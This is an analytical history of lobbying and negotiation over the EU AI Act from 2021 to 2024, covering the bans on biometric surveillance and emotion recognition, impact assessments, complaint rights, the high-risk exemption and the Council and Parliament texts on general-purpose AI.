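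The authorities wanted to ban automated recognition of people in public places, whoever used it and for whatever purpose. They also wanted bans on using biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender or politics, on AI that predicts whether a person will offend, on social scoring by companies, and on reading emotions except for purposes such as health and research. They said outside bodies should generally check high-risk systems before sale. They called the draft's failure to mention the people on whom AI is used a "blind spot" and urged lawmakers to give those people rights and remedies.

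This opinion carried more weight than an ordinary submission because it came from regulators who enforced the existing law and would have to apply it alongside the new one. They also had an interest in the outcome, as they asked for data protection authorities to become the national supervisors of AI. In the end, governments could choose other bodies for most of that work.

Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021) is a joint statement that 114 organisations issued on 30 November 2021. EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and seven other groups drafted it and addressed it to Parliament, the Council and the national governments, which by then controlled the text. It has nine goals with proposed changes to particular articles, so it is much easier to compare with the law than the broad requests of 2020. Most of its proposed bans were already in the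 joint opinion, and EDRi had been asking for several of them since 2020, so a member of Parliament who adopted one could have taken it from the statement or the joint opinion.

The coalition kept campaigning for two years. In December 2022, 163 organisations asked for better protection of migrants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. As the trilogue began in July 2023, 150 organisations published a list of demands in EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people’s rights* (2023). The campaigners had the most to lose at this stage, because Parliament had accepted many of their requests and the Council had accepted few. In September, *Making the AI Act work* (2023), which the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote for the European AI & Society Fund, a funder of civil society groups, warned that the closed negotiations put those gains at risk.

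The table shows how far apart the institutions were when they started to bargain, and where they ended up.

| Subject | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | Nearly all users of listed high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers |
| Live biometric identification in public places | Police ban with wider exceptions than the draft | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Police ban with three narrower exceptions |
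| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predicting individuals' crimes | No ban | Ban, including predictions from past offences | Ban if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Complaints | To an authority | To an authority, then to a court | To an authority |
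| Explanation of decisions | None | Yes | Yes, for most listed high-risk systems |
| Way out of the high-risk category | If the output is "purely accessory" | If there is no "significant risk" and the authority does not object | If there is no significant risk and one of four conditions is met |

### Impact assessments before use

The Commission had left out the compulsory human rights impact assessment that civil society groups requested in 2020. In November 2021 the coalition proposed that anyone who wanted to use a high-risk system should first have to identify the groups it was likely to affect, and assess its effects on their rights, on accessibility for disabled people and on the environment. The results would go into the EU database. The coalition reasoned that a developer cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use a product, so the customers have to check too.

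The data protection authorities accepted this reasoning but asked for less. They wanted users to carry out the data protection assessment required by existing law, taking account of the particular setting. They did, though, quote the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which in 2020 had urged public and private organisations to assess how AI could harm fundamental rights.

Parliament's position of June 2023 required nearly everyone using a listed high-risk system to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Council's position had no such rule, and more than 60 organisations wrote to the negotiators on 28 September to defend Parliament's requirement, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments* reported.

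Article 27 of the Act keeps the duty only for public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city hall that ranks job applicants with AI must first assess the effects on their rights, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software does not have to.

The assessment itself resembles what the coalition proposed. Organisations must list the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect, a requirement close to the 2021 wording. They must also describe the risks, the human oversight and what they will do if things go wrong. The assessment omits the environment, accessibility and Parliament's requirement that organisations try to involve representatives of the people concerned.

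Of the five demands, this one provides the strongest evidence of civil society influence. The request was early and detailed, the Commission had rejected the idea, and the Council had not taken it up, so the rule must have entered through Parliament. The main alternative explanation is the influence of the Fundamental Rights Agency, which had argued for the general idea before the coalition did but had not supplied the same list of contents.

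The campaigners also gained stronger rules on public registers. The Act requires public authorities to register their own use of listed systems, which the draft did not, and to add a summary of the impact assessment. Residents can therefore usually find out whether their local council uses such a system, but entries about policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section.

### Facial recognition in public places

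Support for a complete ban on remote biometric identification went beyond privacy groups. The European AI Forum, whose members represent AI companies, wanted to extend the draft's ban to private actors working for public authorities and to the analysis of recordings, and to remove the exceptions based on the type of crime. The heads of the EDPB and EDPS (2021) warned in a press statement that the technology "means the end of anonymity" in public places. In their joint opinion, the two bodies also argued that a camera system looking for one suspect in a railway station has to process the faces of thousands of other people, and that there will almost always be enough suspects to justify leaving it on.

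Mesarčík and colleagues opposed a general ban because they thought existing laws already dealt with many of the concerns and precise rules could deal with the rest. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, told Tech Monitor that facial recognition had benefits for security. Alexandra Geese, a Green member, expected a hard fight because the interior ministers were "adamant about wanting it".

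Parliament voted for the complete ban in June 2023. It also wanted to limit the analysis of recordings to cases connected with a serious crime, and to require a court's permission. The Council wanted to keep the police exceptions and to treat the analysis of recordings simply as a high-risk use.

The final round of the trilogue began on 6 December. An official told Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, that negotiators worked through a night and did not get to the bans until six in the morning. Henning's *The Member States’ Wish List* reproduces the text that the Council put forward and cites Euractiv reports that Parliament's negotiators were divided. Dragoș Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, seem to have supported the Council's demands for a time. García Pérez's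 party governed Spain, which then chaired the Council. Brando Benifei opposed the demands, and Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on counter-demands.

The list of crimes for which police may search for a suspect with live facial recognition became shorter between the Commission's draft and the final Act. The draft covered 32 types of offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The Council's paper of December 2023 listed 19 and raised the threshold to four years. The Act kept that threshold but lists 16, without computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. In an emergency, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours, compared with the 48 the Council had proposed. They must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system, although in an emergency they may register it later.

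The campaigners wanted no exceptions at all, so none of them had asked for a shorter list of crimes. Parliament adopted their position, and the exceptions became narrower than in the Commission's draft even though several governments were asking for wider ones. Parliament could probably trade its demand for a complete ban for these narrower exceptions. The campaign therefore seems to have had more influence than a comparison of its submissions with the Act would suggest.

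Police who search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, which they may request up to 48 hours after they start. They do not need it to first identify a suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime. Like the draft, the Act leaves shops and stadiums outside the ban.

### Emotion recognition and crime prediction

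The Commission's draft did not ban emotion recognition. It required organisations to tell people when such a system was in use, and it classed tools that detect emotions as high-risk when police or migration authorities used them. Access Now, EPIC, the data protection authorities and the coalition wanted a ban. Parliament agreed to a ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education.

The governments were willing to accept a ban in the last two. At a meeting of their ambassadors on 29 November 2023, Denmark's representative argued that any ban "must be proportionate", according to minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained, and the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took similar positions. The Council's trilogue paper limited the ban to workplaces and education, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. The Act's wording is almost identical. An employer may not use a camera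 to judge whether staff are bored, but a police officer may still use a system that claims to detect a suspect's fear, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. Campaigners and data protection authorities helped to put the ban on the agenda, but the governments decided its scope.

The ban on crime prediction has a similar history, but Parliament got more of what it wanted. The authorities argued in 2021 that using a computer to classify people by what they might do, regardless of what they decide, offends human dignity. The coalition asked for a ban in November, and the two rapporteurs included one in their draft report of April 2022. Parliament's final version of the ban covered predictions based on a person's profile, personality, location or past offences.

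Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool" in October 2023, and Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland spoke against a complete ban a month later. The Council then offered a paper that would only have stopped the police from placing someone under investigation solely because of a prediction, without reasonable suspicion and without a meaningful human check.

The Act bans using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. This is stricter than the Council's offer, because it forbids the assessment itself and not just an investigation that follows from it. Because of the word "solely", the police can still combine a profile with other evidence, and can use AI to support a human judgment already based on verifiable facts about a crime. The ban generally does not cover software that predicts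 which streets will have burglaries.

Campaigners also influenced, or at least agreed with, changes to the other bans. The Act extends the ban on social scoring to companies, as the data protection authorities and the coalition had asked. The Council had already accepted this change in December 2022, so it was not a concession to Parliament. The coalition also asked to drop the condition that scoring must happen "over a certain period of time", but the Act kept it.

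### Complaints and explanations

The draft gave people no rights of their own. Someone who suspected a bank's software had treated them unfairly could not use the new law to ask for an explanation or to complain. EDRi and the coalition asked for rights to an explanation, to a remedy in court, and to refuse to be subject to systems that broke the law. They also wanted public interest organisations to be able to file complaints, each of which would trigger an investigation.

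The rapporteurs proposed a right to complain in April 2022, and the Council's December position also let people complain to the market surveillance authority. The right to complain was the easiest demand for governments to accept because it created no new body or deadline. In June 2023, Parliament went further by adding a right to challenge the authority in court and a right to an explanation.

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not guarantee an investigation or a reply. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the part that AI played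 and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, and EU or national law can restrict it further.

The coalition had wanted explanations for every decision made with the help of AI, but it got a narrower version. It did gain a related duty, which EPIC had also requested, to tell people when a listed high-risk system is used to make or help make decisions about them. The Act was also added to an existing EU directive under which consumer organisations can bring collective actions.

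The EU's data protection law is a serious alternative explanation. It already included a right to complain and rules on decisions made entirely by machines, and Belgium had reminded the Council of those rules in 2021. Lawmakers could have copied this model without any campaign. The campaign's own contribution may have been to extend the idea to decisions in which a person has the final say, as when a bank employee follows software's recommendation to refuse a loan. The older rules often did not cover such cases.

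### The way out of the high-risk category

Under the Commission's draft, any system intended for a listed use was high-risk, however small its part in the final decision. Industry had disliked this approach from the start. DigitalEurope had argued in 2020 that a company's own precautions should count, and in the feedback round techUK wanted to limit the high-risk category to systems with a high probability of harming someone. Documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory show that Google told the Commission it feared lawmakers would add too many criteria or lengthen the list.

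The Council and Parliament disagreed about most police uses of AI, but by June 2023 both had accepted that a listed use should not automatically make a system high-risk. The Council's position of December 2022 excluded systems from the high-risk category if their output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's position of June 2023 set a test of "significant risk". A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify a national authority, which would have three months to respond.

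In September, 118 organisations asked EU legislators to restore the Commission's version, in a letter published as Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023). They objected that companies subject to the law would decide whether it applied to them. They also warned that careful developers would lose out to careless ones, countries would interpret the test differently, and authorities would lack the staff to check. BEUC, the consumer organisation, repeated the request on 2 October. In an internal paper quoted by Maggiore and colleagues, Parliament's own legal service also criticised the "high level of subjectivity left to companies".

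The negotiators kept the exemption but rewrote it. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment. A program that converts job applications into a standard format could qualify. Systems that profile people are always high-risk, which rules out a program that ranks the applicants.

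Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, without the three-month wait that Parliament had wanted. The 2024 text requires them to document their reasoning and enter the system in the EU database. This registration duty appears in the Council's trilogue paper as a compromise proposed by the Commission.

The 118 organisations blamed "Big Tech and other industry players" for the exemption. Industry probably had some influence, because its requests came early enough and the result matches their purpose. But the wording of Article 6(3) is closer to the Council's test, which was based on how much the system contributed to a decision, than to techUK's, which was based on the probability of harm. Governments also had their own reason to avoid supervising trivial tools. Industry still had complaints after the exemption. When the Commission consulted on draft guidelines for the high-risk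 category in 2026, business groups warned that the guidelines could cover too many systems, according to MLex's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*.

### What the governments wanted for police and borders

The evidence of influence is much better for governments than for anyone else, because they were lawmakers and because Maggiore and colleagues obtained more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the governments' ambassadors.

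The Commission's draft excluded AI used only for military purposes, as well as foreign authorities that cooperate with EU police under international agreements, but it had no exclusion for national security. In autumn 2021 Belgium proposed adding one, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. In November 2022 France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. A source in Parliament called the exclusion one of the toughest battles and said, "we lost it". The exclusion is in the Act, and it applies whoever carries out the work, including private companies.

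France also wanted police to be able to use signs of religion or politics, such as a badge, to search for people who were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. It made the request in a paper of 24 November 2023, and the Council's trilogue text included an exception for cases where such characteristics had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. The Act bans systems that use biometric data to deduce a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, and does not include that exception. But the ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, or categorising such data in law enforcement. Henning, writing just after the deal, thought that Parliament had largely won on this point. Maggiore and colleagues concluded a year later that the police would be free to use the systems. Which view is right depends on how broadly courts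 read the clause on law enforcement.

The coalition had wanted to ban profiling at the border that restricts the right to seek asylum. Greece asked for prisons and border zones to be explicitly excluded from any ban. The Act allows the main migration uses of AI but classes them as high-risk. It also lets governments waive the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, if they consider the rule disproportionate for policing, migration or asylum. The coalition had wanted to bring large EU databases on migration and security fully under the law, but the Act gives them until the end of 2030 to comply.

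Police forces have claimed credit for many of the exemptions, according to Statewatch's *EU’s secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report*. The police have a reason to exaggerate their success, and Statewatch, which campaigns for civil liberties, has a reason to believe them. The ambassadors' minutes are stronger evidence because they were not written for the public.

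### How the two sides judged the result

Civil society groups were disappointed, although most recognised some gains. Henning summarised AlgorithmWatch's reaction, writing that the deal contained more bans than the Commission's draft but still had loopholes. Angela Müller, who led AlgorithmWatch's policy work, said governments seemed to have supported "some of the most foolish systems" imaginable. Sarah Chander of the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice, which had signed the 2021 statement, later called the Act "a pro-industry instrument". Statewatch complained of a "silicon curtain of secrecy" around police use of AI.

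The governments of France, Greece, Italy and Portugal did not answer when Maggiore and colleagues asked them for comment, so their reasons have to come from the minutes. They described the technologies as useful against serious crime and terrorism. France also warned on 15 November 2023 that companies might move to regions where fundamental rights "did not play a role". This argument could be used against almost any restriction, and France gave no example of a company that planned to leave.

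Lawyers disagree about how much the exemptions will matter. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects them to have little practical effect, since a use the Act does not ban can still be illegal under national constitutions and other laws. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, of the University of Amsterdam, pointed to rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that interpret the national security exception narrowly and hold private companies to EU law. Rosamunde van Brakel, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less reassured, because oversight usually starts after a violation and the people affected often cannot complain or do not trust the authorities.

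An early test came in 2025, when Hungary made taking part in Pride events a criminal offence and used facial recognition against protesters, according to Tech Policy Press' *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability*.

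## How general-purpose AI entered the draft, 2021 to 2022

Most of the disputes over bans and high-risk rules concerned systems with a known purpose, such as recognising faces or ranking job applicants. The Commission's draft had no rules for AI that customers could use for almost anything. Outsiders pointed this out in the 2021 feedback round. Over the next year, as each country chaired the Council in turn, Slovenia proposed to exempt the developers of such AI from any duties, France proposed to give them many of the duties for high-risk systems, and the Czech Republic left it to the Commission to decide later how those duties should apply.

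### A law built on intended uses

Under the draft, a system's risk class depended largely on its "intended purpose", the use its provider had in mind and described in material such as the instructions. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a paper from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, uses image recognition to show why this is difficult to apply to general-purpose AI. Software that looks for skin cancer has one intended purpose, as does software that looks for potholes. A system that can do both has two, and a general-purpose system can have many more, including some its developer never thought of.

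OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 in 2020 through a "text in, text out" interface that customers could try on "virtually any English language task", according to the announcement quoted by Open Future. A small recruitment firm that adapted the model to rank job applicants would be selling a high-risk system, and would have to show that the system's training data were suitable and its results accurate. OpenAI had chosen most of that data, but could argue that the law did not apply to it because it had not intended the model for recruitment. If the model rated applicants with foreign names lower, the firm would be responsible for a fault it could not trace, and other firms building on GPT-3 might have the same fault in their products.

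In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) compared regulating general-purpose AI systems under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

### What safety-focused groups asked for in August 2021

The Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August 2021, two days before the feedback round closed. The institute's *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021) highlighted three of the paper's ten recommendations, including a request to assess all of a system's risks instead of classifying it by a single use. The institute pointed out that the draft would regulate an AI that assesses students' performance, but not the biased recommendations that the same AI might make in educational materials.

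Two sets of course notes, *Brakel2021FLIPosition* and *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, quote other parts of the paper. The institute warned that future systems "will be even more generalised than GPT-3" and wanted providers to assess every intended use and foreseeable misuse. One note-taker objected that the number of foreseeable misuses might be infinite, and the other objected that the proposal lacked a detailed description of how the assessment would work.

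The institute's other requests were not specific to general-purpose AI. It wanted the law to address harm to society, such as the targeting of voters with personalised messages, as well as harm to individuals. It also asked for a wider ban on manipulation, a right for affected people to take legal action, and a channel through which developers could report concerns to a regulator. Its boldest request was to let the planned European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national regulators, change the Act "on its own and without restrictions". Lawmakers did not give the board that power.

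The second submission came from researchers at two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and at a university in Valencia. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) named GPT-3 and MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, as examples of increasingly general systems. They described a company that adapts a general language model to make decisions in healthcare or the courts. The draft did not make clear whether this company or the model's original developer had to meet the requirements, and they warned that this could create loopholes.

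The 2021 submission "strongly" recommended working out which uses of general-purpose AI were high-risk, and how the law should treat them, before such systems dominated the market, but it did not propose a rule. It was vaguer than the 2020 response by Belfield and colleagues, which asked for the high-risk requirements to cover suppliers of multi-purpose components. Belfield and Hernández-Orallo signed both submissions. Because the 2021 submission did not specify who should have which duties, almost any later rule on general-purpose AI would match it.

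Clarke and colleagues were more precise about other parts of the draft:

- **New high-risk areas.** The Commission could add a use to the high-risk list only if it fell within one of the eight existing areas. They wanted to remove this condition. AI assistants that give people financial, legal or medical advice, for example, did not seem to fit any of the areas.
- **Harm to society.** The Commission should be able to list systems that harm society even if the harm to each person is negligible, such as assistants that favour certain products or ideologies. Providers should also have to assess such harm.
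- **Adversarial testing.** The article on accuracy and security should mention "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, along with rewards for people who find faults.
- **Computing resources.** The Commission should be able to add new kinds of information to the public database. The computing power used to develop a system was one example of what might become important.
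- **Incidents.** Like Belfield and colleagues in 2020, they wanted an anonymous incident database, now to be built from the reports that the draft already required.
- **Hidden use of AI.** The same requirements should apply to a company that uses AI to produce an insight, destroys the model and lets its staff apply what they learned.

The first request failed. Under the final Act, the Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight areas. The requests on testing and computing power loosely resemble the Act's later rules for the most capable general-purpose models. However, the researchers proposed adversarial testing as an optional measure for high-risk systems, and they did not ask for immediate disclosure of computing power or suggest using it to decide which models need stricter rules.

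### Slovenia's Article 52a

On 29 November 2021 Slovenia circulated the first compromise text, which included a separate title on general-purpose AI. Under Article 52a of the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), selling or using such systems "shall not, by themselves only, make those systems subject" to the law. Anyone who sold or used a system under their own name for a purpose covered by the law, or built it into a product covered by the law, would become its provider, with all the duties that involved. The text gave open-source systems no special treatment.

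Slovenia's reason, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), was that a developer might have little or no influence over whether its customers' products complied. The report also mentions that several governments wanted to reconsider how the law divided duties along the supply chain. An explanatory passage in the new text urged developers to cooperate with their customers "as appropriate", but Article 52a did not require them to.

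Lilian Edwards, a law professor who wrote an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought Slovenia had given the duties to the wrong party. In a passage reproduced by Open Future, she argued that customers would almost never have a right to see the training data or make the developer change the model. She objected that the text "exculpates the large tech suppliers", naming Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

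Risto Uuk, the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy, has since given a kinder account of the Slovenian text. His *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) calls it the "first move" in adapting the Act and the earliest hint that the Act's approach had a gap. By contrast, Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) and Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* both treated the change as excluding general-purpose AI (GPAI) from the Act's scope.

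The wording supports Open Future's view. In its summary of the changes, Slovenia wrote that selling a general-purpose system "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the law. Clarke and colleagues had found it unclear whether the developer or its customer had to comply, and Article 52a made clear that the developer did not.

Uuk was more critical at the time. In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, Shrishak and Uuk (2022) acknowledged that the Council's text had introduced an article on general-purpose AI, but objected that it "still fails to address the harms" from such systems. Slovenia put the subject on the Council's agenda and gave other governments a text to amend, so "first move" is fair in that limited sense, but it was not a first step towards duties for developers. Uuk has reason to present the Act's history as steady progress, because he helped to campaign for those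 duties and his later article defends the Act against the charge that ChatGPT made it obsolete.

### France's Articles 4a to 4c

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and presented a very different text on 13 May. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) deleted Article 52a and added three articles.

Under Article 4a, the new duties applied even if the developer released only a "pre-trained model" for customers to adapt. Article 4b covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. Its developer would have to meet the requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and most of those on instructions for users. The requirements on human oversight and automatic logs would not apply. Developers would assess their own systems and would have to give customers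 the information they needed to comply, though trade secrets would be protected.

France's solution to the missing purpose was for developers to read any mention of a system's intended purpose in these requirements as its "possible use" in high-risk settings. A company selling a language model would therefore have had to consider recruitment, exam scoring and lending, even if it had planned for none of them.

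Article 4c let a developer avoid all of these duties by explicitly excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Developers that learned of "statistically significant trends" of misuse had to act to prevent more of it. But a company could have claimed the exemption with a sentence in its terms of use, and a regulator would then have had to show that the company had reason to expect misuse. France also exempted small and medium-sized developers, however widely their models were used.

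The articles were close to what the Future of Life Institute was asking for. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*, published in March 2022, put general-purpose systems first among ten subjects, and the institute's May paper proposed wording for Articles 4a to 4c. Under that wording, developers would have to comply fully with the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and with the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems and have an outside body check them before sale.

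The institute argued that this would help European business. A flaw in a general-purpose system could spread to hundreds of products, and it would be cheaper for the developer to check the system once than for every customer to try. Most developers were large American or Chinese companies, while many of the customers were small European ones.

| Text | Duties of general-purpose AI developers |
|---|---|
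| Slovenia, November 2021 | None |
| Future of Life Institute, May 2022 | High-risk requirements as far as possible, with an outside check |
| France, May 2022 | Most high-risk requirements, with self-assessment and exemptions |
| Czech Republic, September 2022 | High-risk requirements, in a form that the Commission would decide later |
| Council position, December 2022 | Unchanged from September |

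The institute's requests came before the French text. Its May paper describes France as still reviewing governments' comments and considering moving Article 52a to 4a, so the institute knew about the plans for the text. The matching article numbers are weak evidence that the institute influenced the text, because it seems to have taken its numbering from France. The two definitions of general-purpose AI are also similar, with the same list of examples from image and speech recognition to translation, because both come from Slovenia's text of November 2021.

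The institute defined a system as general-purpose if it was "able to" perform many functions. France changed the definition to require that the provider intend the system to perform them. This went against the institute's purpose, which was to make the rule independent of the provider's intentions.

Others had also asked for developers to share the burden. The institute borrowed much of its argument about small companies from the Dutch organisation ALLAI. It also noted that Axel Voss had suggested a version of its proposal in a draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee, and that many governments had commented on Slovenia's article. France named none of them, and explained the change in the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2022) as a way to ensure "a fair distribution of responsibilities" along the supply chain. The institute probably strengthened the case for including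 developers, but the evidence does not show that France would have acted differently without it.

In June, Shrishak, a technology fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and Uuk asked lawmakers to state explicitly that developers were responsible. They also criticised Parliament, whose rapporteurs had included no amendments on general-purpose AI in their draft report of April 2022. For the time being, the Council was ahead of Parliament on the issue.

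### The Czech texts and the Council's position

The Czech Republic became chair in July 2022 and at first kept the French approach. By then critics were objecting to how this would affect open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion that Stability AI released that summer. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that the Council's plan would burden volunteers and researchers without making the use of AI safer. He wanted the law to exempt open-source models until somebody used them for a high-risk purpose. In September Parliament's legal affairs committee supported exempting open-source systems until someone charged money for them, but wanted limited duties for other developers.

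The third compromise text, dated 23 September in Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022), kept general-purpose AI in the law but removed the direct duties. The Council of the EU (2022) explained that the Commission would instead adopt an implementing act specifying how the high-risk requirements applied to general-purpose systems. An implementing act is a detailed rule that the Commission makes under an existing law, without a new vote in Parliament. Before adopting it, the Commission would have to carry out a detailed impact assessment and consider whether the requirements were technically feasible.

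Governments adopted this approach on 6 December, accepting in principle that developers should have some obligations but imposing none immediately. According to the European Commission's page on the position, *Council of EU*, the Commission would also have to consult before it adopted the act. That would have given industry and campaigners another chance to argue about the details, this time with the Commission.

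### The pressure on both sides

The public letters about the Czech text came after the change of 23 September, so they cannot have caused it. Ten European software associations asked the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the law in an open letter published by BSA. They called its inclusion a "fundamental departure from its original objective" and warned that the French proposal would severely affect open-source developers.

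The US government sent the EU a "non-paper", an informal position paper, on the September text. It argued that applying the risk-management rules to all general-purpose AI providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". It said suppliers might not know how or in what setting customers would use a system, so they could not assess its risks as the law required.

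Ten civil society organisations, including EDRi and Access Now, replied to such arguments with a joint letter dated 25 October 2022 (Future of Life Institute, *Civil society letter GPAIS October 2022*, 2022). They wanted developers and users to share the duties according to their "level of control, resources and capabilities". They argued that only a handful of companies developed general-purpose systems, and that all of them had money, computing power and some of the world's best researchers.

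This description did not fit EleutherAI, a group that had started as a volunteer project and whose GPT-NeoX-20B was on the institute's own list of influential general-purpose systems. Later that autumn, Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* also called for developers and users to share responsibility. But Mozilla, which makes open-source software itself, would have exempted non-commercial open-source releases if the developers published the information that others needed to comply.

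The US government pointed out that the developer does not know how customers will use the model, while Edwards and the institute pointed out that customers do not know how the developer built it. Both were right, but neither point shows that the other party could take on all the duties alone. Dividing the duties could deal with both problems, with the developer testing and documenting the model and the customer assessing the particular use. France had moved in this direction by requiring developers to pass on information, but it also asked them to manage the risks of uses they could not see.

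Private lobbying is harder to date and could have mattered earlier. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent a seven-page paper to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. The company wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but accepted that customers could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed AI as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. TIME obtained the documents from the Commission, including a record of a June 2022 meeting at which OpenAI raised concerns about how general-purpose systems would be classified. OpenAI told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for its comments.

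OpenAI's request was private at the time. In February 2023, a few months before TIME's article, Corporate Europe Observatory published a report on lobbying by larger companies. The campaign group used documents from the institutions to argue that Google and Microsoft had pressed for the duties to fall on companies that put general-purpose AI to high-risk uses, which it presented as an effort to weaken the law behind closed doors. The documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted. The group's view of how much the companies achieved is less reliable, because it exists to expose corporate influence and governments had their own doubts about the French text.

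The June meeting took place early enough to have influenced the Czech text. The September paper may have been early enough too, but TIME did not say whether OpenAI sent it before or after the 23rd. OpenAI and the software associations wanted general-purpose AI kept out of the high-risk rules, whereas the Czech text postponed the decision on how those rules would apply. Its emphasis on technical feasibility does reflect industry's main complaint, but Engler had raised practical objections in public, and a government that doubted whether the French rules would work could have reached the same compromise without hearing from OpenAI.

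The letters of September and October did not shift the Council's position in either direction. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on AI Act* reports that the provisions on general-purpose AI were the same in December as in late September. The two campaigns may have cancelled each other out, since they asked for opposite changes. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, six days before the ministers adopted their position and too late to affect it, but Parliament had not yet settled its own.

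## The deal on general-purpose AI, 2023 to 2024

By January 2023, two months after its release, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says its popularity surprised EU legislators. Parliament was still working on its position, and the Council's text left the rules for general-purpose AI to a later decision by the Commission. The last open call for comments had closed in August 2021, so anyone who wanted to influence the new rules had to get a meeting, publish a letter or send lawmakers a private paper.

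### Parliament's rules for foundation models

In March 2023 Parliament's rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, proposed to class AI as high-risk if it could write complex texts without human oversight. That would have covered ChatGPT, whatever people used it for. Axel Voss objected that the proposal would cover many activities that were "not risky at all".

Lobbying of Parliament peaked in March 2023, according to a report that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published that November. *Byte by byte* counted 277 meetings about AI that members of Parliament had registered that year up to 12 October. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of them, and civil society for about a tenth. Sixty-seven of the meetings took place in March, including seven with the American Chamber of Commerce and four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member,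 told the group that OpenAI had shown her what ChatGPT could do and asked for "flexibility", and that Microsoft staff had wanted voluntary commitments.

Parliament dropped the high-risk proposal and created a separate category for foundation models. The campaign group attributes this to the lobbying, and the timing fits. But the rapporteurs wanted a broad majority and Voss belonged to Parliament's largest political group, so they had a reason to give way to him even without the lobbying.

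The new category moved the rules from finished products to the models they are built on. Parliament wanted developers to deal with problems such as language bias while building a model, regardless of how customers later used it.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Article 28b of its text required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts. They also had to test and document their models and register them in the EU database. According to Parliament's summary of the vote, developers of generative models, which produce text or images, also had to disclose that content was AI-generated, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted data used for training.

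The European Parliament applied these rules to every foundation model, regardless of how its developer distributed it. A volunteer group that gave its model away would have had the same duties as OpenAI. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* pointed out that Parliament's exemption for open-source AI did not cover these models.

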